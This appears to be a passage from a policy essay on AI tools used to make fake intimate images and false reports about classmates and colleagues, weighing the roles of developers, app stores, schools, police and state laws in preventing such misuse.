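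Some work, however, helps against both catastrophic misuse and peer misuse. A system that spots suspicious accounts, for example, can be useful against both a would-be bioterrorist and a schoolboy. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk tends to reinforce concern about others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilized the public for long, whereas warnings of nearer harms, such as job loss or damage to mental health, raise concern. If warnings about peer misuse have the same effect, people who fear a catastrophe also have a reason to talk about it, because doing so could build support for regulating AI.

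### What leading developers could change

A more practical objection is that leading developers have little control over the tools most abusers use. According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-made abusive material comes from open-source models, as do most of the models people have adapted to produce it. If a boy uses a nudify site built on such a model, no test at OpenAI or Anthropic would have stopped him. The last row of the table covers this situation, in which the team's work achieves very little.

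This objection is probably right about dedicated nudify sites, although no study has traced which models they run on. But Grok, a leading developer's assistant, became a major source of such images within days, and app stores have distributed many general editing apps that can make them. The lawsuit over false psychological reports also concerns a leading developer's chatbot.

Some developers of open-weight models are large companies that could do more before release. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular families of open-weight video models. Only one of the technical reports described testing for sexual content, and none described testing whether users could restore a model's ability to generate it by training the model further. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them. Five of the licenses prohibited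 non-consensual intimate imagery, but a developer cannot enforce a license on people who run their own copies.

Filtering illegal images out of the training data may not be enough if a model can combine things it learned from separate legal ones. Kale and colleagues trained an image model on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but included no picture of a blond person in glasses. The model could still produce the combination. Since the experiment used only harmless features, other developers could run similar tests without breaking the law.

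Developers can also try to remove a model's ability to produce sexual content. Most current methods are fragile, but Kamachee and colleagues cite one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on such content while leaving the model able to learn from harmless pictures. Both removal and filtering also limit consensual sexual images, because making them takes much the same abilities as making abusive ones.

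Kamachee and colleagues dispute what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that a developer's restraint would change nothing because unsafe models are already public. They cite research on digital piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find pirated copies.

The comparison with piracy is helpful but imperfect. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute. He might give up or look for another tool. The piracy research also concerned changes to search results, not to copying software, so it is better evidence for action by search engines and app stores than by model developers.

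### Who is best placed to act

Ding and colleagues divide the technology behind fake intimate images into 11 categories, from training data to payment processors. Several kinds of company could therefore interrupt the process, and schools and police can also act.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Filter training data, test before release, and monitor use on its own servers | Cannot recall or monitor copies of an open-weight model |
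| App maker | Refuse an edit, limit repeated attempts and close accounts | The operator of a nudify site profits from the abuse |
| App store | Remove apps and advertisements, or threaten to | Users can still go directly to a website |
| Social platform | Remove images and suspend accounts | Acts mostly after the image exists, and sees little of private chats |
| School | Teach, support victims and discipline pupils | Often learns late or not at all |
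| Police | Seize devices, identify makers and pursue operators | Slow, and a heavy response to a child's first offense |

There is a strong argument for putting much of the responsibility on the model developer, app maker and store, because they can act before anyone has been hurt. But of the 63 American state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed in May 2026, the vast majority targeted individuals who make, request or share the images, and only five explicitly covered technology companies.

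Even laws that cover the companies differ in whom they reach. Tennessee's applies to tools designed to make such material. Arkansas's allows the state to sue a tool's provider if someone has used the tool to make such material and the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. Ding and colleagues point out that a nudify site with no customers yet could fall under Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. An ordinary photo editor that someone has misused could fall under only Arkansas's. The Verfassungsblog article favors more liability for AI providers that make such images possible, which would give developers a financial reason to act early.

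Which organization is best placed to act depends on the product. The operator of a nudify site is unlikely to stop itself, and the developer of the underlying model may be unable to stop it, so the companies that help customers find and pay for the site are better placed to act. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked search engines to steer users away from such tools and payment companies to stop serving their sellers. Infrastructure companies also have power over these sites. One of the largest deepfake sites shut down that May after a service provider permanently withdrew its service.

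When one company owns both the model and the app, as with Grok, it is best placed to act because it can change the training data, refuse harmful requests and close users' accounts. Thorn writes in *AI generated child sexual abuse* that companies that build or deploy generative AI have "the power and the responsibility" to help prevent harm, and this is most clearly true of a company with that much control. An app store can also put pressure on a company that is reluctant to act. Ding and colleagues cite an NBC News report from April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualized deepfakes.

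Schools and employers know things that technology companies don't, and may be the only ones who can tell that an official-looking report about a pupil or colleague is false. But they are not always good at finding out who made a fake. According to the review of research on young people, pupils may stay silent for fear of being known as informers, and false accusations about who made an image can spread. The police are better at identifying the maker because they can search a suspect's phone, but they usually get involved after the image has spread.

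Some people would rather spend money on education, victim support and better laws than on new AI safeguards. Kale and colleagues acknowledge these people's worry that safeguards could create a false belief that technology will solve the problem. The worry is reasonable, especially for written harassment, where a chatbot cannot know what is true. But a photo editor that refuses to make a harmful picture of a girl protects her without requiring her to report anyone, which neither education nor prosecution can do once the picture exists.

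### Separate tests and separate owners

One compromise would be to give peer misuse its own tests and responsible staff but leave it out of frameworks written for catastrophic risks. This approach would fit with a proposal by Kale and colleagues that governments require risk assessments specific to child safety before companies deploy AI systems.

The argument for handling low-skill peer misuse separately is that the frameworks identify a few capabilities dangerous enough to stop a release. To include fake nudes of classmates, a company would have to either lower its severity threshold so far that many other harms would also qualify, or make an exception for this one. It would also need different tests, because ease of misuse depends on the finished product as well as the model.

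The case against handling peer misuse separately is that companies already do so, and the teams responsible have less power to delay a release. Qiwei and colleagues want the subject at the center of AI safety partly because researchers have treated it as peripheral. A separate process could easily keep it peripheral.

The compromise would therefore need to give someone the authority to hold back a feature. A company could publish a limit on how often untrained testers may succeed in misusing the feature, and let a named executive withhold it until the product meets that limit. Holding back one feature is much less disruptive than delaying a whole model. xAI, for instance, could have released Grok's other functions on X without letting users edit photographs of real people.

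The tests need not cost much. Paying 300 people $50 each to attempt the purple-hat task would cost $15,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of the largest laboratory trial in biology. Staff time would add to this, and the company would have to repeat the test when the product changed. Even so, the test would take very little away from work on catastrophic risks, which weakens the objection that developers must choose between that work and measuring low-skill misuse. However, safeguards that slow a popular product could cost far more than the test.

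A child-safety assessment alone would miss adult victims and fakes that are not sexual. A fuller set of tests would include altering a photo of an adult colleague, imitating a teacher's voice and writing a false complaint about a named person. A company whose product edits photos of people or copies voices has a strong reason to test for peer misuse, while one that sells only a coding tool has little. The maker of a general chatbot falls in between, since its product can write a convincing lie about someone but usually cannot detect that the claim is false.
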